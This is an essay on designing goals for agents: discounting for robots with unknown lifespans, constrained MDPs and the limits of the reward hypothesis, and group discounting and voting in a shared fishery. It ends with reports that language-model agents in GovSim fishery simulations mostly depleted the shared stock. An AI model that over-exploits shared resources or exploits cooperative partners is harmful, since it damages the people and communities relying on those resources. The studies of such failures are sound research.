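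Most robots don't have a known last day. A designer can still plan over a shorter period, such as a day, but a robot that values only the ore it collects by midnight has no reason to have any charge left then. The designer therefore has to specify what state the robot should be in at the end of the period. Wawerla warns that simple targets, such as a full battery every night, don't usually lead to the best behaviour. To set a better target, the designer would have to know what a partly charged battery is worth the next morning, which depends on all the days that follow.

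### A discount factor for an unknown lifespan

Wawerla gives several reasons for discounting a robot's reward. Discounting encourages prompt work, reflects the owner's ability to invest money she receives earlier, and allows for the robot's eventual failure. It also keeps the total reward finite, so that a program can compare policies that run forever. This last reason is only a convenience, and any discount factor below 1 would work.

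The other reasons call for very different factors. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a payment delayed by about 14 years loses half its present value. Wawerla and Vaughan's factor of 0.9997 per second halves the value of work every 39 minutes. If this factor were the robot's chance of surviving each second, the robot would last 56 minutes on average. Such heavy discounting makes sense only for urgent work. Wawerla and Vaughan also suggest that an owner can adjust the factor to tune the robot's behaviour, but the same number affects how long the robot charges and whether it ever comes back.

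When the robot's lifespan is unknown, the risk of failure is the best justification for discounting future rewards. If the robot has a 0.99 chance of surviving each step, it has a 0.99<sup>10</sup> chance of surviving to collect a reward ten steps away. Maximising the expected total reward is then the same as maximising a total discounted by 0.99 per step, and the designer doesn't need to choose a last day.

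Toda and Miyamae apply this to the Fungus Eater. Suppose that fungus and ore appear together at half the forks, that each fungus provides energy for three steps, and that the robot has one step of energy left. It can take one unit of ore now and stop, or eat and have three more chances to find ore. If it has a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, those chances are worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 1.22 units, so it should eat. If the chance is 0.8, they are worth only 0.98, so it should take the ore. With a constant survival chance, the best policy is to keep a fixed reserve and eat whenever its energy falls to that level. If the robot becomes more likely to fail as it ages, the reserve should shrink.

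Toda and Miyamae also had students at Hokkaido University play the game without telling them when it would end. Many kept a steady reserve of about five steps of energy. In the group Toda and Miyamae analysed most closely, the most common reserve fell from five to four when fungus and ore became more plentiful. In another group, fungi were so rare that the best policy was always to take ore, but the students still often chose fungus. Toda and Miyamae thought the students might have found it boring to finish early and watch the others play. They call the evidence inconclusive, and they had not worked out which survival chance would make a reserve of five the best choice. In an earlier experiment where the students knew which step would be the last, most followed rules that ignored changes in the probabilities, although the display equipment sometimes malfunctioned.

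A designer may not know the survival chance either. Suppose she thinks her robot is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.99 chance of surviving each step, or fragile, with a 0.8 chance. The discount factor for the first step is the average, 0.895. If the robot is still running after ten steps, it is probably sturdy, and the factor for the next step rises to about 0.97. Seen from the start, the discounting is heavy at first and lighter later, much like hyperbolic discounting. But it causes no reversals if the robot updates its estimate as it survives, because its original plan already used the later factors.

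A single survival chance also assumes that every action is equally dangerous. If a mine shaft is more likely to wreck the robot than the trip to the charger, the designer has to model the risk of each action separately. The designer must also decide whose loss counts. If a wrecked Fungus Eater could never be replaced, its owner would lose all the ore it might have mined. But if the owner could send another within a month, she would lose only a month's ore and the price of a robot. A discount factor based on the first robot's lifespan would then give too little weight to the ore its replacement could still collect.

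## A forager with a limit on risk

Toda's Fungus Eater avoids danger only because a wrecked robot collects no more ore. Other agents set a limit on risk. Suppose a small animal wants to gather as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk of injury at or below 0.1 per trip. It can forage in the bushes, which yields 1 unit of food at no risk, or in an open meadow, which yields 3 units at a risk of 0.2. The animal can still forage if it is injured.

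If the animal goes to the meadow with probability *q*, it gathers 1 + 2*q* units on average at a risk of 0.2*q*. It stays within the limit if *q* is at most 0.5. The best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin before each trip, which yields 2 units on average at a risk of exactly 0.1. Always choosing the bushes yields half as much, and always choosing the meadow exceeds the limit.

Computer scientists call this a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one total while keeping others at or above set levels. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a government that must limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. Under such constraints, the best policy that randomises may be much better than any policy that doesn't, although an agent without constraints never needs to randomise to do its best.

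The best choice on a day when the meadow is open also depends on how often it is closed. If floods close it on half of all days, the animal can go there whenever it is open, because its average risk over all days is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Szepesvári notes that it is hard to get people to accept randomised decisions, because they want to know who is accountable for them and why they were made. An animal that remembers its last trip could instead alternate between the two patches and get the same averages. But if policies can use neither chance nor memory, even finding out whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large case.

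### A preference that reverses overnight

The forager's goal breaks independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Suppose the animal chooses the next day's patch in the evening, when there may be an even chance that rain will keep it in its burrow, with no food and no risk.

| Plan | Average food | Risk | Within the limit? |
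|---|---|---|---|
| Bushes, no chance of rain | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Meadow, no chance of rain | 3 | 0.2 | No |
| Bushes, unless it rains | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Meadow, unless it rains | 1.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

When there is no chance of rain, the animal prefers the bushes, because feeding in the meadow would exceed its limit on risk. When it may rain, both plans are within the limit, so it prefers the meadow, which yields more food.

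The goal also breaks continuity. The animal prefers the coin toss to the bushes, and the bushes to a certain trip to the meadow. Continuity requires some odds at which a gamble between the coin toss and the certain trip is exactly as good as the bushes. But the coin toss is already at the risk limit, so adding any chance of the certain trip makes the gamble unacceptable.

A defender of independence can object that the animal won't keep to its plans. If the morning is dry, the meadow carries a risk of 0.2 again, and an animal that recalculates will not go. The same happens when its coin lands in favour of the meadow. It can keep to its plan only if its calculation still includes the rain that might have fallen. This objection is serious if the animal simply cares about being injured, but weaker if the limit covers a group. A company with a thousand robots and a legal limit on its average accident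 rate can send half of them to the meadow, and has no reason to change the plan when they arrive.

### Putting a price on risk

A designer might try to replace the limit with a penalty, so that the animal maximises its food minus λ times its risk. The bushes are then worth 1 and the meadow is worth 3 − 0.2λ, so the two are equal when λ is 10. The animal would forage only in the meadow at any lower λ, and only in the bushes at any higher λ.

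A penalty of 10 doesn't solve the problem, because every mixture of the two also scores 1. An animal that always went to the meadow would score as well as one that tossed a coin, while taking twice the permitted risk. Szepesvári makes the same point about penalties in general and compares it to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, every strategy breaks even on average, but the opponent could exploit any strategy other than playing all three equally often.

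A penalty on risk that changes over time can work. Suppose it starts at 9.8, rises by 0.5 after each trip to the meadow and falls by 0.5 after each trip to the bushes. The meadow is worth 1.04 at first, so the animal goes there. The penalty rises to 10.3, which lowers the meadow's worth to 0.94, so the animal goes to the bushes. The penalty then returns to 9.8, and the animal keeps alternating, averaging 2 units of food at a risk of 0.1. It maximises a single number on every trip, but the formula for that number changes after each one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed formula of this kind can express a broad class of goals that includes constrained ones.

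Designers can also set a penalty far too low. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse one, a car would have been rated acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

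### Five conditions for a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its reward, a single number that it receives at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true. They define a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

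The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Together they guarantee that each whole history has a utility. A designer could then define each step's reward as how much the step raises the utility of the history so far, but calculating this might require a record of everything that has happened.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for such a record. It concerns what happens when the same step *t* comes before two possible futures, *A* and *B*. The step may shrink the difference in utility between them, but only by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing except the step:

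*u*(*t*, then *A*) − *u*(*t*, then *B*) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)).

For example, if an animal prefers a future with berries to one with seeds, eating a nut first may weaken that preference but can't reverse it. When all five conditions hold, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(*t*) times the utility of the rest, where γ(*t*) acts as a discount factor that can vary from step to step.

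The forager breaks two of the five conditions, so no reward represents its goal. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about constrained goals with their own example. Their theorem does not settle whether Sutton's hypothesis is true, since a supporter can reply that a goal that breaks independence is confused. Completeness is also open to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to exclude goals that involve incomparable values, such as Helen's health and her friendship.

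### What several rewards can express

Some goals break only the fifth condition. Suppose a parent bird can forage in the morning and in the evening, and should go out exactly once, no matter when. A reward that depends only on the session and the action can't express this. If an evening trip raised the bird's total, going out twice would beat going out only in the morning. If an evening trip lowered the total, staying in all day would beat going out only in the evening. So an evening trip must leave the total unchanged. The same is true of a morning trip, so all four schedules tie.

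Abel, Dabney and colleagues described an abstract version of this problem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) and found efficient algorithms that check whether any reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two rewards with thresholds solve the problem. Each of the bird's trips earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 per session, the discounted total must be at least 2 for the first reward and at least −8 for the second, so the discounted number of trips must lie between 2 and 8. Going out only in the morning (about 5.3) or only in the evening (about 4.7) meets both thresholds, while never going out (0) and always going out (10) each miss one.

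Miura proves that enough rewards with thresholds can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that no policy randomises and no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, though there may be very many of those. The method can fail when policies randomise. If always choosing the bushes and always choosing the meadow were both acceptable, no set of thresholds could rule out tossing a coin between them. The thresholds also only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so they don't show which acceptable policy yields the most food.

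Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. So, except in trivial cases, no single reward can match a rule that gives one reward absolute priority over another, maximises the smallest of several totals, or counts how many totals reach a set level. The same is true of the forager's rule, which maximises one total once another has reached a threshold. An example of a trivial case is a meadow with a risk of only 0.08, where no policy could break the limit and a reward for food alone would be enough.

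Ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard. A designer may only want one particular policy to come out best. If that policy uses neither chance nor memory, she can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate sensibly prefer the stricter standard, because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find. But the forager is still a problem under the weaker standard, because any reward that makes the coin toss optimal makes both fixed choices optimal too.

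Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what an agent could do, rather than what it does. For example, an animal might need to be able to get back to its burrow at all times. A designer who knows the terrain can penalise every place from which the animal can't return, but she would have to work out a new list for each terrain. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward expresses such a goal in every environment.

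### Giving the reward a memory

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) defend scalar reward in a different way, proposing that intelligence and its related abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On this view, a squirrel that maximises its food may learn to remember where it buried its nuts because remembering brings it more food. Their proposal could be true even if some goals can't be written as rewards, so the forager is not a counterexample. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes the proposal. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) extend the objection to general-purpose AI that is meant to act in accordance with human values.

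A more direct defence is to add information to the state, the description of the situation on which the reward depends. If the state includes whether the parent bird has already gone out that day, the designer can reward its first trip and penalise its second. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and his co-workers resolved the abstract version this way.

Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise the idea by adding a "stock", a running total of what the agent has received. Without discounting, the designer can choose a function *f* and set the reward for each step to *f*(new stock) − *f*(old stock). The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to *f*(final stock) − *f*(initial stock). The agent therefore maximises the expected value of *f*(final stock). With discounting, this works only for some functions.

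For example, suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples. Its stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and *f*(*x*) = −|*x*|. The first three apples each earn a reward of 1, and a fourth would earn −1. If the same agent starts at −2, it collects two. In the video game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent that could reach various specific scores, depending on its initial stock.

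A stock also lets the designer express caution. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that an ordinary reward can't, in general, produce this caution with the discount factors designers normally use. With a stock, the designer can let *f* be the square root, which makes the certain total worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

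Adding to the state therefore fixes goals that break only the fifth condition, but it doesn't fix the forager's goal. A stock records what has happened, while the limit on expected risk also covers what might have happened but didn't. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a reward based on a stock can represent only expected utilities, which always satisfy independence. A larger state doesn't help with Helen's incomplete preferences either, because a reward would still assign each of her options a number and so rank them.

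Their own method, distributional dynamic programming, tracks the probability of every possible total, not just the average. In tasks that end after a limited number of steps, it can pursue some goals that no reward can represent, such as treating every policy with any chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable. However, the goal must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance decides the starting point. The forager's goal fails this test for the same reason that it breaks independence. The bushes are better than the meadow on a dry morning and equally good on a wet one, but the meadow is better when the morning could be either.

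The designer can instead limit the number of injuries that actually occur. Suppose the animal makes ten trips and its state includes how many injuries it has had. It loses more than 10 units of food for each injury after the first. Its best policy is to go to the meadow until it is injured and to the bushes from then on.

| Policy over ten trips | Average food | Average injuries | Chance of two or more injuries |
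|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin before each trip | 20 | 1 | 26% |
| Meadow until the first injury, then bushes | 18.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

The second policy yields about one unit less food and never leads to a second injury. If a second injury would kill the animal, this limit protects it better than the original one. A reward can express this limit.

### Do organisms break the conditions?

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) accept the theorem but argue that organisms break two of its conditions. In their view, an organism's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to reproduce. Evolution has led to many ways of doing this, and nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. They conclude that survival is a standard for organisms to meet and doesn't give a complete ranking, so the completeness condition fails.

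This argument is weak. A grasshopper never has to choose between living as a grasshopper and living as grass, so the lack of a ranking between them isn't a gap in any animal's preferences. And a pass-or-fail standard does rank every pair of outcomes, because a pass beats a fail and two passes tie. A reward of 1 for surviving to reproduce and 0 for failing would represent that ranking.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument against independence is better. They grant that having several drives is not enough to rule out scalar reward, since a formula can combine the drives into one number, with weights that depend on the animal's state. But bodily variables such as temperature have lethal limits, so they think a drive often sets a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". As with the forager, its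 best policy may be to forage only half the time, chosen at random.

However, a lethal limit applies to the animal's actual temperature. An animal can freeze to death even if its expected temperature was safe. A reward that depends on the state of the animal's body can represent such a limit, just as it can represent a limit on actual injuries. Independence fails only if the animal limits its expected risk, and Hamidi and Deacon offer no evidence that any animal does so. They cite findings that different dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting different features of a reward. This suggests that the brain doesn't rely on one reward signal, but an animal could combine several signals and still make choices that satisfy independence.

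Biologists could test for a breach directly by letting an animal choose between a safe patch and a dangerous one, then repeating the choice with an even chance that the gate to both patches stays shut. An animal that keeps to a limit on expected risk should choose the dangerous patch more often when the gate may stay shut, provided it has learned the odds and commits to a patch before finding out whether the gate will open.

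## A community that shares a fishery

Five boats fish the same lake, which holds 100 fish at the start of the season. The fish they leave double by the next season, up to the lake's limit of 100. If each boat takes 10, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the boats can take the same catch every season. If each boat takes 20, the most it can hold, no fish remain and the fishery ends after one season.

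Each boat still gains by taking more than 10. Suppose one boat takes 20 while the others take 10. The 40 remaining fish grow to 80, and the boats must leave 50 to restore the stock, so next season they can take only 6 each. The greedy boat has gained 10 fish and lost 4, and the other boats have each lost 4. Every extra fish reduces the group's catch next season by two, but the boat that takes it loses only a fifth of that. If all five crews reason this way, they empty the lake, although anyone with a discount factor above 0.5 would rather have 10 fish every season than 20 once. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of outcome the tragedy of the commons.

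Kuipers (2018) argues in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that robots will do the same if each maximises its own reward. A utility function could in principle include everyone's welfare, but designers usually define it as the agent's own expected reward because that is easier. Such robots exploit any partner that makes itself vulnerable by holding back, which destroys trust and therefore cooperation. Kuipers therefore wants robots to follow social norms, as people do when they all drive on the same side of the road.

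His argument is strongest for robots that meet once or care little about the future. Suppose the other four crews respond to any greedy catch by taking as much as they can from then on. A boat that takes 20 now gets 16 next season, when five boats divide 80 fish, and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 34.4, while taking 10 every season is worth 100. With a factor of 0.5, taking 20 now is worth more, at 28 compared with 20. A selfish robot should take only 10 if its discount factor is above about 0.68, provided that it can see what the others take and expects them to retaliate.

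### A planner that reverses its own plan

Suppose the crews agree to obey a single planner. It counts the harm that catching each extra fish does to all the crews, so it has no reason to let one boat profit by harming the others. But it still needs a goal, and the community's members may disagree about how much the future matters. Ingrid uses a discount factor of 0.9 per season, while Tomas uses 0.5. The planner gives them equal weight by averaging their discounted values.

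| Seasons from now | Ingrid's weight | Tomas's weight | Group's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The planner also maintains a harbour that everyone uses. It can do a repair that provides 10 units of benefit now, or a better one that provides 14 next season. The better repair is worth 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 to the group, so the planner chooses the 10 now. It also plans a second repair, which offers the same choice one season later. Today, 10 units in one season are worth 7.0 to the group and 14 units in two seasons are worth 7.4, so the planner intends to wait for the 14. But when next season comes, the choice is again between 10 now and 14 a season later, and the planner takes the 10.

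Neither member alone would reverse the plan, because Ingrid would always wait for the 14 and Tomas never would. The group reverses it because Tomas hardly cares about distant seasons, so the planner's choices about them mostly follow Ingrid's preferences. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum has this bias towards the present if at least two members with positive weights have different discount factors and all members value each season's benefits in the same way. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group gives a benefit *t* seasons away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*), which is hyperbolic discounting.

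Jackson and Yariv then ask whether some other way of combining preferences would do better. They assume that all members share the same stream of benefits and that each discounts exponentially. They place three conditions on the group's utility function:

- Unanimity: if every member prefers one plan to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency: adding the same first season to two plans doesn't change how the group ranks them, and neither does changing benefits that both plans share.
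- Smoothness: the function is twice continuously differentiable, so it has no jumps or kinks.

They prove that a function that meets all three must use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator, whose preferences alone determine the group's ranking.

A planner that uses the members' average discount factor, 0.7, can reject a change that every member wants. Suppose a change of plan would bring 4.7 more units now, 14 fewer next season and 10 more the season after. Ingrid values this at 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2, and Tomas at 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2, so both want it. The planner values it at 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2 and rejects it. This problem disappears if all members have the same discount factor, or if only two seasons matter.

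*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports how people choose on behalf of such a group. Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices, each setting the payoffs of three group members. In one pair of choices, the members' payoffs came from the following plans, with discount factors of 0.2 for member 1 and 0.9 for member 2.

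| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the participants took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second, which maximises the total. Across all such choices, three-quarters were biased towards the present and only one person was time-consistent. Just under a third behaved as if they cared only about the total, while the others also seemed to dislike inequality.

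Nobody in the experiment had to wait, and nobody revisited a choice later. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, therefore argue that the experiment provides little evidence about whether people abandon their plans. To test that, the experimenters would have had to let participants choose a plan, pay them the first part, and then offer them the choice again.

### Weights that change with time

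Millner and Heal make a similar objection to the theorem. Its time-consistency condition requires stationarity, meaning that delaying two options equally never changes how the group ranks them today. It also assumes time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future options by the same rule every season. A planner can violate both and still keep to its plans.

To do this, the planner multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every season. After one season, Ingrid's and Tomas's weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64 and 36 per cent. The better harbour repair is then worth 14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5), or about 10.6, which is more than 10, so the planner waits as it had intended. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) likewise finds that a group can be time-consistent without being stationary.

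After ten seasons, however, Tomas's weight is only about 0.3 per cent. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally at 60. Ada spends her share quickly while Bertha saves. A planner that returned to equal weights ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. They think most people would find this unfair because Ada has already enjoyed her share. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2014), who studied household spending and strongly rejected fixed weights but found considerable support for changing ones.

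The defence is weaker when the membership changes. If Tomas's equally impatient daughter takes over his boat after ten seasons, she inherits his tiny weight without having received his early benefits. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes successive generations better, since whoever is alive makes the decision.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that the same problem can arise within one agent. Each day, the agent can work or play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it makes the same calculation every day, so it always plays and ends up with the worst of these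 plans. It can avoid this by keeping a weight for each motive that changes to reflect its past choices.

Pitis also proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights come partly from the old plan and partly from a fresh start. Suppose the planner keeps Ingrid's weight at 1, and nine-tenths of Tomas's new weight comes from the old plan and one-tenth from a fresh start. His weight then falls towards 0.2 instead of zero. His daughter would have some influence, but the planner could no longer promise to keep every plan.

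Other ways around the problem weaken the unanimity condition. *Decreasing Impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) justifies using the geometric mean of the members' discount factors, which is about 0.67 for Ingrid and Tomas. This respects unanimity when each option is a single benefit on a single date, but not when benefits arrive over several seasons, so a planner that used it would still refuse the three-season change that both members want. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes another modified unanimity condition, by Feng and Ke, that is compatible with members who discount exponentially.

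### Voting on plans

Members could vote on plans instead of combining their utilities. But as with Helen's three motives, majority voting can produce a cycle in which each plan loses to another. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. The table shows one set of numbers that fits their example.

| Plan | Benefits in seasons 1, 2 and 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
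|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The late plan beats the steady one by two votes to one, the early plan beats the late one, and the steady plan beats the early one. The voter with the middle discount factor doesn't decide the outcome, because a different pair of voters supports each winning plan. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles arise whenever no majority shares a discount factor, unless something restricts the available plans.

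The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a more general result. Suppose a community wants a method that turns its members' rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. Arrow showed that no method can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the community.
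- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the community ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the community always adopts.

The third condition excludes many familiar methods. Suppose five crews rank a quota, a shorter season and a ban on fine nets, and an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three crews rank the quota first, the shorter season second and the ban last. The other two rank the shorter season first, the ban second and the quota last. The shorter season wins by 7 points to 6. If those two crews now move the ban to last place, the quota wins by 8 points to 7, although no crew has changed which of those two options it prefers.

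Some votes are reliable despite Arrow's theorem. If the crews vote on one number, such as this season's total catch, and each prefers totals closer to its own favourite, the middle favourite beats every alternative. If the favourites are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80, a total of 50 beats 60 because three crews want 50 or less. Jackson and Yariv note that votes on plans can also be transitive if switching between any two plans only moves benefits earlier or only moves them later. Communities can therefore avoid some cycles by limiting what they vote on, but somebody has to set the limits.

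### The case for adding up utilities

Arrow's conditions use only the order in which members rank options, not how strongly they prefer one to another. The economist John Harsanyi used gambles to include the strength of preferences, and his theorem is the strongest argument for a weighted sum. As Pitis states it, if the members and the group each satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

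This rules out many other goals, such as maximising the utility of the worst-off member. It also gives the planner a reason to accept a loss for one crew when others gain enough. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, or even guarantee that they are positive, unless the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer.

Equal weights have no clear meaning until the planner can compare one member's utility with another's. Suppose a ban on fine nets raises Ingrid's utility from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers Tomas's from 0.6 to 0.3. The total falls by 0.2, so the planner rejects the ban. Utilities ten times as large would represent Ingrid's preferences equally well, but the ban would then raise the total by 0.7, and the planner would accept it. The planner could set each member's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but that would give a member who fishes for fun as much influence as one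 who would go hungry without the catch.

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. If Ingrid thinks the fish will recover from a bad season and Tomas doubts it, the planner must first decide which probabilities to use. Some people also reject the independence condition for a group. The economist Peter Diamond objected that it makes a fair lottery no better than favouring one person. If two crews have equal claims to a single licence, a planner that maximises the sum is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving Ingrid the licence. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that fair treatment benefits the crews, so their utilities should include it.

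### Generations without end

If the fishery lasts forever, the planner also has to weigh the interests of people not yet born. Two principles seem reasonable. Under equal treatment, swapping the benefits of different generations leaves a plan equally good. Under the Pareto principle, a plan is better if it benefits one generation and harms none.

These principles can conflict directly. Consider two plans, with each generation's benefit in order:

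- Plan A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.
- Plan B: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The first generation does better under plan A and every other generation does equally well under both plans, so plan A is better by the Pareto principle. But both plans contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so rearranging the generations can turn one plan into the other. If all generations must be treated equally, the two plans are therefore equally good.

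One reply is that equal treatment should cover only swaps among a finite number of generations. This removes the contradiction, but Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies both principles even then. Continuity means that small enough changes to every generation's benefit can't reverse a strict preference. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that even without continuity, the planner can't have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every infinite plan, that satisfies both principles.

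Each familiar rule has a drawback. Discounting favours earlier generations. A long-run average treats generations equally, but ignores an extra 10 fish given only to the first generation. Another rule is to prefer a plan whose running total eventually stays ahead, an idea that *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* traces to von Weizsäcker in 1965. This rule cannot rank some plans. For example, if one plan gives 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another gives 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the lead changes with every generation.

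A real fishery will not last forever. If the planner knew that exactly 50 generations would use the lake, adding up their benefits would satisfy both principles. But the planner doesn't know how many generations there will be, and the best plan may depend on that number. For example, the boats should take all 100 fish in the lake's last season.

### Quotas, reserves and bargains

Communities can still protect a fishery without agreeing on a complete ranking of plans. Kuipers's *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016) describes limits on grazing as the norm that makes a shared pasture sustainable. The equivalent on the lake is a quota of 10 fish per boat. Almost any member would prefer it to an empty lake, and even Tomas, with his discount factor of 0.5, would be no worse off.

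A fixed quota can fail after one bad season. Suppose the 50 remaining fish multiply to only 80. If the boats still take 50, they leave 30, which multiply to 60. Taking 50 again leaves 10, which multiply to 20, and the boats then empty the lake. A reserve works better because it fixes the number of fish the boats leave. If they always leave 50, they take 30 after the bad season and the stock returns to 100. But each crew gets only 6 fish that year. If a crew needs 8 to feed itself, the community also needs a store of dried fish from better years.

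Rules also require enforcement. A boat that takes 10 extra fish gains 6 over two seasons, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must exceed 12 fish for cheating to lose fish on average. Kuipers notes that societies pay for police, courts and prisons to enforce their rules, and that informal penalties also deter people from taking advantage of others' restraint.

Members who value future fish differently can bargain within the quota. Suppose Ingrid gives Tomas 5 of her fish this season, and he gives her 2 in every later season. The repayments cost him 2 in discounted value and are worth 18 to her, so he gains 3 and she gains 13. Any repayment between about 0.6 and 5 fish a season benefits both. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains, here a repayment of about 2.8 fish a season. Multiplying all of one person's utilities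 by ten doesn't change the result, so the planner needn't compare Ingrid's utility with Tomas's. But the result depends on what each would get if they failed to agree, so it favours a member who would do well without a deal. The agreement also requires a binding contract, since next season Tomas would rather not repay.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a simpler rule used by fishers at Alanya in Turkey. Each September they drew lots for named fishing spots, then moved along by one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and nobody had to work out how much a good spot was worth to each crew. The rule didn't limit the total catch, however.

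In *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, Kuipers argues that agents need approximations, such as simple utility models, rules and examples of good conduct, because no single agent can calculate how its actions will affect society's long-term welfare. In *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016), he proposes choosing rules by their overall good effect. This works when one rule leaves everyone better off. But when a rule helps Ingrid and harms Tomas, judging its overall effect again requires a way to weigh the gain against the loss.

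### Tests with people and language models

In laboratory experiments in the early 1990s, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that people used a shared resource much less wastefully when they could talk to one another, even when nobody could enforce what they agreed. Groups did better still when they could also agree on penalties.

Researchers have since given similar tasks to AI agents based on language models. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents play fishers who alternate between choosing their catches and discussing them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version with three or five agents that lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the stock collapses. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource. The same paper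 cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they had nothing to lose by doing so.

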